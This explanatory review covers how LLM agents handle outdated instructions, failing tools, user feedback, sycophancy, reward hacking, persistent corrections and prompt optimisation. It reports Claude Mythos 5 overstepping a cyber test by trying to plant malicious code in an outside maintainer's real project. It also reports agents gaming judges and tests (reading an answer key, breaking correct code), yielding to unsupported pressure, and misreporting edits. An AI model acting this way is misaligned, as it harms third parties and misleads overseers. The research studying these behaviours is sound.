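Agents acted on an outdated line mainly when the task needed what the line described. Every fix in the first project ended with running the tests, whereas no bug in the third required the file that the line named. In the second project, agents went to the old folder in 39 of 40 runs when the bug report was vague. They still did so in 16 of 40 when the report named the faulty function, even though it sometimes gave the correct location as well.

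The outdated test command had little direct effect. Agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version of the command they had. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 7.8 tool calls per run with the outdated command and 5.8 with the corrected one, but this result is tentative because the difference is no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Mehtiyev and colleagues found no clear difference elsewhere.

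The outdated test command also appeared to succeed. It ran no tests because the old folder no longer existed, but the agents had passed its output through a second command that shortens it, and the system reported success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check of the bug fix tested nothing. The agents usually recovered within a few steps. But in the 133 runs that used an old location, they mentioned the problem in only 21 final reports and never corrected the file. Leaving the file alone was reasonable, since the prompt asked only for a bug fix. But if the agent doesn't report the problem, the developer doesn't learn of it, and it recurs in the next session.

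Deleting the test command did not reduce the number of calls Sonnet made. It still made 7.8 per run, because it had to work out how to run the tests. When agents need the information in a line, correcting the line is better than deleting it.

### The card-sorting test

In those projects, an agent could find the change by reading the code or looking for the missing folder. An agent can detect other changes only from the results of its actions. If one of the shop's two parcel-tracking services stops working, the assistant gets a failed request and has to decide whether to try again or switch to the other service.

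Psychologists have studied this kind of adjustment in people since the 1940s with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. A person matches cards by colour, shape or number and learns only whether each match was right. After several correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning. People typically err by continuing to use a rule after the feedback has ruled it out (perseveration), or by finding the right rule and then failing to keep using it.

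In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) gave the test to ten models. A rule counts as complete after five correct matches in a row, and its score is 5 divided by the number of guesses it took. Unfinished rules score zero, and the final score is the average over all rules. With three possible rules, a player who reacts to the first wrong answer typically needs six or seven guesses, for a score of 0.83 or 0.71. Eleven human participants averaged 0.84 when they could see their earlier moves, which is close to the best possible result.

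The best models matched or exceeded the human range when they received the cards as text. Weaker models had more trouble, especially with pictures of the cards. Most of their errors came after they had found the right rule, when they drifted from it or went back to one that the answers had ruled out. Strong models can therefore detect an unannounced change when finding the rule is the whole task. An agent at work has other things to do and has not been told to expect a change.

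### Tools that silently stop working

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts the test for agents. The agent schedules meetings over 90 turns and has three groups of tools that all look up free times. Only one group works at any moment, and tools from the other groups return a bare failure message. The working group changes after turn 15. After turns 40 and 65, it changes to a group that worked earlier, changes to a new one, or, as a control, stays the same. The tool descriptions never change.

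Ye's main measure is set-shifting accuracy. For the period after each of these points, Ye takes the share of the agent's look-up calls that went to the working group, sₖ, and multiplies the shares:

Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K

An agent that sends 80% of its calls to the working group of tools in each of three periods scores 0.8³ ≈ 0.51. An agent that calls all three groups on every turn sends only a third of its calls to the working group, so it scores 0.04 even though it always reaches a tool that works. A low score can therefore mean either that an agent keeps calling a broken tool or just that it makes unnecessary calls.

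GPT-5.5 was mostly of the second kind. Its average score was 0.14, but it completed between 69% and 100% of turns, depending on the sequence of changes, because it usually called the working group along with others. DeepSeek-v4-pro scored higher, at 0.38, but often settled on one group early and stayed with it. In one run, it never left the first group. After that group failed again, its reasoning included "All failed", and it proposed a time from a supporting tool for comparing time zones. If each call costs little, GPT-5.5's habit of calling extra groups would be the better one.

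Ye then added an instruction to reuse whichever tool had last succeeded, switch groups as soon as one failed, and avoid mixing groups in a single turn. The last two columns show how often agents missed the working group altogether when it was new.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Missed a new group before | Missed a new group after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% | 0% |
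| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% | 0% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% | 44% |
| Gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% | 52% |

The rise from 0.14 to 0.86 overstates GPT-5.5's improvement, because the instruction forbids mixing groups and mixing is what had kept the score low. The fall from 18% to 0% is a better sign of real adaptation, and DeepSeek improved twice as much on that measure. The two weaker models barely responded, so a developer can't assume that such an instruction will work on a cheaper model. The instruction also warns the agent that tools can stop working, which is part of what the agent was supposed to work out for itself.

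A clearer error message had much less effect than the instruction, though there were few runs. When failed tools reported that they were temporarily unavailable, GPT-5.5 scored 0.05 instead of 0.06 on one sequence of changes, and DeepSeek scored about the same as before. Both models could read that a tool had failed, but they changed their behaviour only when the prompt included an instruction for handling the failure. The shop should therefore put "if one service fails, use the other" in the system prompt for its two tracking services and not rely on the error message.

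### A model that learned its target was real

The same problem arose with much higher stakes in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. In its reasoning, the model described the maintainer as part of the simulation. AISI (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

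Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the session in October with simulated tools, so nothing the model did could affect anyone. They stopped the replay shortly before the attack and edited the summary of the model's earlier work. Up to 16 edits suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet connection was real. The model then either continued the task or answered direct questions about it.

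With about four edits, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Even with all 16 edits, however, it continued the attack in every sample. Kruthof found a similar gap between restating a brief and following it, but here the model also described the action as harmful in its answers.

An explicit ban worked far better than the facts alone. When the summary also had a section telling the model not to attack, the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples. That 12% rate is still much too high for an action that could hurt someone. Developers would normally put such a ban in the system prompt, where it might work better, but Järviniemi and colleagues didn't test that.

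The researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", meaning that the goal of finishing the task influenced the model's conclusions about the target. When they asked the model whether the maintainer was real, it often gave invalid reasons, which always supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took an instruction file for coding agents as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human developers keep such files. This pattern fits the researchers' explanation, but they lacked access to the training details that could confirm it. And in many attacks, the model's reasoning never mentioned harm to real people.

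The replay was itself a simulation, so a model that suspected this would have been right. Järviniemi and colleagues left out GPT-6 Astra for this reason, but they found relatively little of this suspicion in Mythos 5. Six of the seven models they included often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause real harm. The seventh, the newer Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked.

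Newer Anthropic models also did much better in a separate test with 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. The newer models recognised more often that they were taking a safety test, so the figures may overstate how much better they would behave in real work.

The difference between what a model says it would do and what it does also matters in much milder cases. Suppose a discount offer ends while a customer is chatting with a shop's assistant. Asking the assistant whether it would still give out the code is a poor test, because it may say no and then give out the code anyway. The shop should run a test conversation in which the offer ends halfway through, and check whether the customer gets the code.

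## Whether feedback corrects behaviour

Suppose the assistant fails that test by giving out the expired code, and a supervisor replies that the offer has ended. How much this reply helps depends largely on what it contains.

### What feedback contains

| Feedback | Example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Bare challenge | "Are you sure?" | Somebody doubts the reply |
| Opinion | "I think the limit is 60 days" | The answer this person believes or wants |
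| Error message | "Refund failed: order number missing" | An action failed, and sometimes why |
| Diagnosis | "You counted from the order date, not the delivery date" | Where the mistake is |
| Score | "Helpfulness: 4 out of 10" | How good the reply was, but not what to change |

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much the detail matters. They took answers to difficult questions, mostly about code and mathematics, and had Gemini 3 Flash plant one error in each. In one example, a database command that should delete only inactive accounts deletes every account. Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve the answers. The table shows how often the models fixed the planted error.

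| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, just a request to improve the answer | 86% | 49% |
| Something is wrong | 90% | 60% |
| What is wrong | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

Full instructions removed roughly two-thirds of the errors that each model would otherwise have left. Saying only that something was wrong removed a fifth to a quarter of them. The small model gained more percentage points mainly because it had more errors to fix.

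On short factual questions, feedback has to contain the answer to correct most errors. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, collected 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B still got wrong when asked a second time. Asking again up to the fifth turn repaired two of them, and starting a fresh chat repaired none. Stating the correct answer repaired 75–95%, depending on the phrasing. In a related test, a retrieved sentence repaired 67–76% of such errors if it contained the answer, and at most 16% if it didn't.

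However, much of this correction is copying. Models often also switched to a plausible wrong answer when a user stated one. A model will probably give the right limit after a supervisor writes "the limit is 14 days", but it may give a wrong one after a customer writes "the limit is 60 days".

### Models that check their own work

In 2023, Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer without a supervisor, repeating the process if necessary. In the same year, Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve their reasoning this way without outside feedback. Some of the gains other researchers had reported depended on access to the correct answers, which people don't have in ordinary use.

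Newer evidence suggests that both groups were right, but about different tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models answer questions, review their answers and revise them. They report that the share of all questions on which a right answer became wrong never exceeded 13.25%. On hard tests this measure understates the damage, because few answers are right to begin with. The last two columns below therefore divide by only the answers that were right at first, or only those that were wrong.

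| Task and model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 94% | 0% | 74% |
| Logic puzzles, Mistral Large | 35% | 65% | 6% | 50% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 35% | 38% | 20% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning, Mistral Large | 28% | 27% | 35% | 12% |
| Expert knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 35% | 27% | 16% |

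In the logic puzzles, a model must find a set of true-or-false values that satisfies a list of conditions. Such a set is hard to find but easy to check, so a model that reviews its answer can tell whether it needs changing. On the other tasks in the table, models made about as many correct answers wrong as they fixed wrong ones. Across the subtasks of the reasoning test, self-correction also tended to help more where answers were easier to check (a correlation of 0.65).

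A model can also revise too readily. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. Stav and colleagues compared self-correction with a single attempt, so some of the gains on the puzzles may come from extra computation, which the model could also have used for a longer first attempt. The shop could reasonably ask its assistant to check that each reply ends with the case number. Asking it to reconsider is less likely to help when the question is whether a parcel that arrived in two parts counts as delivered.

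### Good feedback that models fail to use

A model may do badly at self-correction because its criticism is poor or because it can't make use of good criticism. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, isolated the second problem by supplying feedback from a model that could see the correct answer and, for some tests, a full solution. The solving model had up to ten attempts per question. They compared three types of feedback:

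- the bare statement that the answer was wrong
- an analysis by the solving model itself, after it had seen the correct answer
- an analysis by another model, GPT-4.1 mini, usually stronger than the solver

The analyses explained which step had gone wrong, and a filter removed the final answer from them.

Better feedback helped a lot. With the strongest type of feedback, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73% of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 47% when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But every model stopped improving before it reached its target accuracy, the level an ideal model would reach by using all the feedback. Most of the gains came in the first two to four rounds. Even the best models ended 15–25% below the target on AIME and 3–8% below it on GPQA's science questions.

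Telling models only that an answer was wrong worked worse than simple elimination would have. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that ruled out each rejected answer would get every question right by the fourth attempt. Maverick had solved only about 86% after ten attempts. Models tended to return to the same one or two options even after being told they were wrong.

Jiang and colleagues then examined the questions that two versions of Claude 3.7 never solved. They used a model to classify the errors, and human annotators confirmed its labels in 96% of sampled cases. It labelled 63–100% of the errors, depending on the test and the version, as "feedback resistance", meaning that Claude failed to use clear and accurate feedback. Poor feedback accounted for most of the rest.

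"Resistance" includes cases where a model understood a hint but couldn't carry it out, as well as cases where it was reluctant to change. In one task, models had to multiply five-digit numbers by the rules of base 16, and none scored above 20%. Lack of skill seems a more likely explanation for those scores than reluctance. Jiang and colleagues found no link between resistance and a model's confidence, the familiarity of the topic or the number of reasoning steps. Making the model's word choices more random barely helped. Generating 25 answers and discarding those already rejected helped more, but accuracy still fell short of the target.

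These were early-2025 models, and today's would solve many more of the problems at the first attempt. In the shop's case, if a second clear correction doesn't work, a tenth probably won't either, and a person should take over.

### Corrections from real users

Users' feedback is seldom this careful, but it still helps. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also took 1,000 complaints and corrections from real conversations and asked models to revise the replies, with and without seeing the feedback. They kept only feedback that would apply to anyone asking the same question, which excluded requests such as making a recipe vegan. Seeing the feedback raised the share of issues resolved from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one.

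This is consistent with *Feedback Friction*, because feedback can bring a large improvement and still leave many errors. The small model left nearly half of the issues unresolved. The exact figures are uncertain because a judge model decided whether each revision had resolved the issue, and its agreement with human annotators on these conversations was only 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.81 on the planted errors, so the evidence that feedback helps is much stronger there.

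Judge models can also miss the benefit of feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected real conversations in which only the revision made with feedback had resolved the issue, then had the judge choose the better revision overall. It chose the successful one in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. The revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style, which the judge seemed to favour. A shop that generates two replies and lets a judge model pick the better one could therefore discard the reply that fixed what its customer had complained about.

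### Agents that repeat a failed call

An agent also gets feedback from its tools. Most agent software leaves a failed call in the context, adds the error message and lets the model continue. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested this on six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights, and found that it made them more likely to write the same call again.

After Gumaan inserted a failed call into the context, the average probability of that call among four candidates rose from 6% to 54%. When the models always chose the most likely next token, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the insertion.

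Either the model misread the error message or it copied the call because the text was there. To separate these effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one that acknowledged the call without saying whether it had worked. The total change in the logarithm of the call's probability then splits into two parts:

copying = log P(call | call and neutral message) − log P(call | neither)

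reading = log P(call | call and error message) − log P(call | call and neutral message)

If the model understood the error, the second part, reading, should be strongly negative. In the largest model, copying added 11.7 and reading added 2.2, for a total of 13.9. Across all the models and both test settings, copying accounted for 83% of the effect. In program repair, the error messages pushed the models slightly away from the failed code, but copying easily outweighed this.

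Gumaan then let one model with half a billion weights work freely on 24 tasks, with different ways of recording failures.

| What the software did after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error message | 42% | 31% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| Replaced the call with a short description of the failure | 33% | 16% |
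| Deleted all trace of the failure | 33% | 80% |
| Kept everything but blocked the exact call | 42% | 8% |

These results weaken the claim that feedback backfires. The model repeated failed calls far more often when the software deleted the failure than when it showed the call and the error. The two experiments' results probably differ because the models in the first would hardly ever have written the faulty calls themselves, so seeing them could only make them more likely. In the second, the model had chosen the failed call, and it usually made the same choice again when it had no record of the failure. Showing the failure is therefore better than hiding it, but describing it in other words or blocking the exact call reduces repetition further.

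Neither of those remedies helped the model solve more tasks, because it often failed for other reasons, such as writing prose where the software expected a call. The instruction not to repeat calls did raise the success rate, although its effect on repetition could be due to chance. Copying was weaker in the larger model of each family, and these tests don't show whether the problem exists in the models that businesses normally use. The shop can find out by searching its logs for identical failed calls.

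### When a challenge should change the answer

A tool error reflects a real failure, but a customer's objection may be wrong, in which case the assistant should keep its answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) defines unsupported yielding as abandoning a right answer when the user objects without giving new information, and rational updating as correcting a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence.

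A challenge can lower accuracy even if it repairs a larger share of wrong answers than it overturns of right ones. Let A be the initial accuracy, y the share of right answers that the challenge overturns, and r the share of wrong answers that it repairs. The new accuracy is

A′ = A(1 − y) + (1 − A)r

If the assistant starts at 80% accuracy, and challenging it changes 15% of its right answers to wrong and corrects 20% of its wrong ones, accuracy falls to 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.72, or 72%. Out of 100 answers, 12 become wrong and 4 become right. To break even, the challenge would have to correct 60% of the wrong answers. At the original rates, it would improve accuracy only for a model that started below about 57%.

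The result also depends on who objects and when. If a supervisor challenged only wrong answers, accuracy would rise from 80% to 84%, because the assistant would never be pushed to change a right one. If she objected to 90% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, only 18% of the answers she questioned would be right, so even an "are you sure?" from her would be good evidence of a mistake. An objection from a customer who objects to every refusal provides no such evidence. The shop could tell its assistant which objections come from supervisors, as long as customers can't fake the label.

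Ma and colleagues tested four open models on factual questions, fact-checking and arithmetic. The user applied pressure by naming a wrong answer and asking whether the model was sure, and provided evidence either as a reference note or as a personal opinion with the same content. The table gives averages over four datasets.

| Model | Abandoned a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrected it after the same content as an opinion |
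|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Both Llama models were more likely to give up a right answer under pressure than to correct a wrong one when given evidence. Qwen3-8B gave up right answers about a quarter as often as the Llama models and corrected wrong ones nearly as often, so a model can be much firmer without becoming much less open to evidence.

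It is harder to train a model to be firmer without also making it less responsive to evidence. Ma and colleagues trained each model to keep right answers under pressure. On the fact-checking questions, this reduced how often Llama-3.1-8B yielded to pressure by 33 percentage points, but it also reduced how often the model updated on evidence by 49–54 points. Training it to accept evidence increased updating from reference notes on arithmetic by 15 points, but also increased yielding by 12. Training for both goals at once failed to improve both abilities in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

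The trade-off is common but not inevitable. On questions about obscure people and works, the same training in firmness reduced yielding in Llama-3.1-8B by 42 points and improved updating by about 10. In some of the cases that Ma and colleagues count as trade-offs, updating fell by only 3 points. They found that many of the same internal components contribute to both behaviours, which may explain why training one so often affects the other.

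Prompts that tell a model to stand firm have a similar drawback. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) compares six methods of stopping models from following a group of scripted peers. Methods that made models better at resisting peers who were wrong also made them less likely to learn from peers who were right. Models did better when they could check the answer independently. For the shop, looking up the delivery date is a better way to handle a disputed refund than telling the model never to back down.

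### Why one flip rate is not enough

Researchers often summarise sycophancy as a flip rate, the share of answers that change after a challenge. In a 2023 experiment by Laban and colleagues, challenges such as "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers on average. But the flip rate depends heavily on what the challenge says, and a model that keeps its answers after one kind of challenge may change them after another.

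Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations about 240 everyday moral situations with eleven frontier models. In some replays the user asserted the opposite verdict, and in others only questioned the model's answer. They measured how often answers changed after each kind of challenge, then subtracted how often they changed when the question was asked again without a challenge. The table shows the difference in percentage points.

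| Model | User asserts the opposite verdict | User only questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

A shop that tested GPT-5 mini only by asking "are you sure?" would conclude that it rarely gives in. Across ten of the models, rankings under the two kinds of challenge were unrelated (a correlation of −0.01), although different wordings of the same kind ranked the models similarly. The two rankings became more alike when models had to answer yes or no. Effects were about 40 points larger in situations where a model's own answers varied from run to run than in those where its verdict stayed the same. Customers tend to argue about borderline cases, so an average over easy questions will understate how often the assistant gives in.

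A flip can also correct a mistake. In a second test, the models tracked a calculation that had a known answer. When challenged, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often worked through the steps again, and under four of the six polite challenges, 85–94% of the replies with visible working ended with the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any new working, and when the user asserted the opposite answer, Haiku gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. A flip rate counts both behaviours as sycophancy, so a tester needs to record whether each answer was right before and after the challenge.

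Small details of a test can reverse its conclusion. The SycEval benchmark found more sycophancy when users objected before the model answered than when they objected afterwards. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that SycEval's milder objections named an alternative answer only when they came before the model's answer. When the late objections named one too, models followed the user 14 to 49 percentage points more often. With this difference removed, late objections had the larger effect in three of five tests. The models were small and open, but the flaw is in the test's wording, so it could affect results for any model.

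### When the score rises and the work does not improve

A model that keeps revising its work to raise a judge's score may find ways to do so without improving the work. This is called reward hacking. It is best known from training, but it can also happen within a single context, with no change to the weights.

Suppose a judge's score is the true quality of a reply plus an error, such as a bias toward long apologies, and that quality and error vary independently and by equal amounts. If software picks the highest-scoring of many replies, about half of the gain in score comes from error and the rest from better quality. But repeated editing can use up the real improvements, and after that the score can keep rising only through changes that exploit the error.

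Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, observed reward hacking in an essay-editing loop. GPT-3.5 acted as both judge and author, and rewrote 23 college application essays over five rounds. The judge's scores rose well above those of human raters, whose scores levelled off and then fell in the last round. The human raters saw continued improvement only in grammar and punctuation. The problem was milder with GPT-4.

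The conversation history seemed to matter more than the choice of judge. The same model's scores stayed close to the human ratings when it saw each essay alone. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. These models are old, but hiding earlier drafts from the judge is still an easy precaution.

The problem persists in newer tests. *COBALT* (2026) gives coding models faulty test cases as feedback, so a model can satisfy a test by making correct code wrong. Even recent models did this to a considerable extent, and training on faulty feedback reduced it only partly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a loop that rewrote prompts learned which keywords its judge scored highly and wrapped every explanation in them, which raised the score without adding content. In other runs, the system found and read the answer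 key. The reported score was 100% in every run that exploited such a weakness, while clean runs scored between 35% and 89%.

The shop would run the same risk if it had its assistant revise each reply until a judge model rated it 9 out of 10 for helpfulness. A person should regularly rate a sample of the final replies without seeing the judge's scores. If the judge's average keeps rising but the person's doesn't, the extra revisions are no longer useful.

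### Agents that keep editing finished code

A request to try again can have a similar effect even without a score. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 60 small programs that were already fairly clean. A simulated user asked ten times in a row for more refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and never named a problem. Five models worked on every program, for 3,000 turns in total.

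The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of those turns. On the 50 shorter programs, Claude Opus 4.8 first declined to edit at about the third request on average, while the GPT models usually kept editing until about the tenth. Before it first declined to edit, GPT-5.4 changed 31 times as many lines as the original programs contained. Most of the measurable improvement in quality came in the first turn. Later turns mainly added code and made its parts more dependent on one another, and agents sometimes removed things they had added a few turns earlier.

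Agents that stopped editing could start again if the requests continued. Opus 4.8 was the quickest to decline, but it later made changes totalling nearly seven times the length of the original programs, more than any other model. Some agents also appeared to say that the code needed no further changes and then edit it in the same turn. On the ten larger programs, Opus 4.8 did this in 72% of the turns in which it said no more changes were needed.

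That last figure is unreliable. The researchers identified the statements with a keyword search, which they checked against the turns without edits. Across all models, the search flagged about 600 turns, of which roughly 170 contained edits. The researchers counted those 170 as search errors in the check, but as agents contradicting themselves in the results. Some may be neither, for instance if an agent wrote that one file needed no changes and then edited another. The edits after a first stop are better evidence because they don't depend on interpreting what the agent wrote.

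Whether these edits are sycophantic is also debatable, because the user asked for refactoring ten times and an agent that obliges is following an instruction. A sensible programmer would probably clean up the code once and then ask what the user still wanted changed. Agents did ask for a concrete goal in 61% of the turns in which they left the code unchanged. More reasoning effort didn't solve the problem, and requests written in the style of an expert led to even more changes. A user can avoid much of this by saying when to stop, for example once the tests pass and no function exceeds 40 lines.

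### Whether a correction outlives the session

A correction's effect normally ends with the session, but many agents now keep notes that they read at the start of later sessions. Corrections can therefore fail in a new way, when an agent accepts a correction but doesn't record it properly.

A model's agreement alone is a poor sign that it has taken in a correction. In the coding tasks of *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026), models acknowledged 93.5% of corrections but revised their work in only 86.4% of cases. In writing tasks, they acknowledged 84.0% and carried out 94.3%. A supervisor should therefore check the next piece of work.

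Errors can also survive an update to the notes. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent in a simulated house whose notes placed it in the bathroom and recorded an unknown substance in a metal pot. The agent then observed that it was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. It corrected the room in its notes but kept the substance, even after observing the empty pot several more times, and its notes later had the wrong room again. This single example was chosen to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

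Notes can also preserve a user's false claims. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) examines agents that give in to a false claim, save it and use it in later conversations. Two turns of correcting the stored notes lowered the failure rate in follow-up chats from 35.3% to 29.9% with one agent program and from 36.5% to 30.9% with another. Withdrawing the claim in conversation worked less well. One strong instruction at the time of saving was about as effective as two turns of editing afterwards. But around 30% of the follow-ups failed even after the notes were corrected, so bad notes caused only some of the failures.

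*TellOnce* (2026) reports that coding agents sometimes repeated behaviour that a user had corrected, even when the feedback was available. It proposes turning each lasting correction into a rule that states when it applies and what the exceptions are. Agents with such rules repeated far fewer of the corrected mistakes and did their tasks about as well as agents without them.

In *Decision Context*, Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026) got a similar result with a system that turns corrections into commands and shows each one only at the decisions it concerns. Agents complied in 95% of cases, compared with 55% when the software retrieved past corrections, and the system added about a tenth as much text. Vahdat and Vaezipoor designed both the system and its 71 test scenarios, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. The approach still makes sense, because an agent given a clear rule at the right moment doesn't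 have to work out what an old correction implies for a new case.

After the mistake with the discount code, the shop could store the rule "check the end date before giving out a code" and show it to the assistant whenever a customer asks about discounts. That would work better than storing the supervisor's message that one offer had ended. Somebody has to remove such rules when they no longer apply, because outdated reminders made models follow old rules in most of Zhu and Yuan's tests. The shop should also let only its supervisors create rules. Otherwise a customer who talks the assistant into a 60-day refund limit could change the answer later customers get.

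## Whether a prompt transfers to new data and new models

Turning every correction into a stored rule takes a supervisor's time, but software can do much of this work. Automatic prompt optimisation takes a prompt, a set of example tasks and a way of scoring the answers, and rewrites the prompt to raise the score. The shop could give such a program 200 old conversations, each labelled with the right decision. The new prompt will almost certainly score higher on those conversations, but it is less certain to work better for next month's customers or with the model the shop uses next year.

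### How software rewrites a prompt

Most optimisers run a loop:

1. Run the current prompt on a batch of example tasks.
2. Collect the errors, with any explanation of what went wrong.
3. Have a model propose an edit to the prompt.
4. Run the edited version and keep it if it scores better.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the model that proposes edits to the prompt the score and a full record of each attempt, including its reasoning, tool calls and error messages. GEPA also keeps many versions of the prompt. It can choose a version for further editing if that version has the best score so far on at least one example, and it more often chooses versions that lead on more examples. An optimiser that only edited the version with the best average score could get stuck.

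On six tasks with the model Qwen3 8B, GEPA beat a standard reinforcement learning method by 6% on average while using up to 35 times fewer trial runs. It improved on the starting prompts by 13% in total, compared with 5.6% for MIPROv2, the leading earlier optimiser. In one case, GEPA turned a one-line instruction for writing search queries into a page of advice. Much of the advice is general, such as searching for what the first search missed, but one of its examples is specific to the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011.

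*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) uses a related method, a cycle of generation, reflection and curation. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) also lets a model revise the procedure for building the context. It reports higher training accuracy than the earlier method with 4.8 times fewer trial runs, but training accuracy is a poor predictor of how well a prompt will work on new tasks.

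### The generalisation gap

When an optimiser picks the highest-scoring prompt, part of any improvement is luck. Suppose it tries 20 versions of a prompt, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and scores each one on 100 conversations. The scores have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so if they vary independently, the best will typically be around 87%. The shop can detect this by testing the chosen version on new conversations of the same kind.

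Fresh conversations of the same kind won't reveal whether a prompt copes with a different kind. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, measure this with a generalisation gap. Let L be a prompt's average loss, such as its share of wrong answers. For a prompt p and new data D′, the gap is

Δ(p; D′) = L_D′(p) − L_train(p)

A prompt overfits, in their terms, when optimising it lowers the training loss but widens the gap. This could happen if the shop optimises its prompt on conversations about shoes and then starts selling downloads.

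| Prompt | Errors on shoes | Errors on downloads | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
| Optimised version A | 10% | 18% | 8 points |
| Optimised version B | 5% | 30% | 25 points |

Although both optimised versions count as overfitted, version A is better than the original for both products. A wide gap is a useful warning, but the shop should choose the prompt with the lowest error rate on downloads.

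Prompts tend to overfit by collecting special cases. An optimiser finds an error and adds a line that fixes it, and after many rounds the prompt is long and full of lines that seldom apply. Fu and colleagues give an example from a counting task. "List each item before counting" helps with every question, while an instruction to count tomatoes as vegetables helps only when tomatoes come up. They combine length and narrowness in one measure of inefficiency:

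I(p) = length in tokens × (1 − average scope)

A rule's scope, from 0 to 1, measures how relevant the rule is across all inputs. A 300-token prompt with an average scope of 0.8 scores 60, and a 1,200-token prompt with an average scope of 0.3 scores 840.

This measure suits counting puzzles better than a help desk. The shop's rule about cancelling orders matters in few conversations, but the shop needs it. TextReg, however, has a model sort each proposed correction as a general rule, a patch for a single case or a matter of style, rather than applying the formula mechanically. The model discards the last two kinds. Corrections that keep coming up are more likely to count as general. After each rewrite, the software checks whether the prompt has become longer or narrower, and if so requests more compact or more general wording that preserves the correction.

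### Tests on shifted tasks

Fu and colleagues optimised prompts on puzzles with three objects and tested them on puzzles with five or seven. They also optimised prompts on one set of school arithmetic problems and tested them on two others. The table shows their results averaged over four small models. The plain prompt only asks for step-by-step reasoning. TextGrad and REVOLVE are earlier optimisers.

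| Prompt | Logic puzzles | Tracking shuffled objects | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 52% | 54% | 91% |
| TextGrad | 48% | 59% | 89% |
| REVOLVE | 49% | 61% | 91% |
| TextReg | 54% | 66% | 91% |

The earlier optimisers helped with tracking but did worse than the plain prompt on logic puzzles. Over all the tests, TextGrad scored about one point below the plain prompt, REVOLVE about one point above it, and TextReg almost five points above it. TextReg's largest reported gain over TextGrad, 11.8 points, arose mostly because TextGrad had done harm in that case. TextReg beat the plain prompt there by only 0.9 points.

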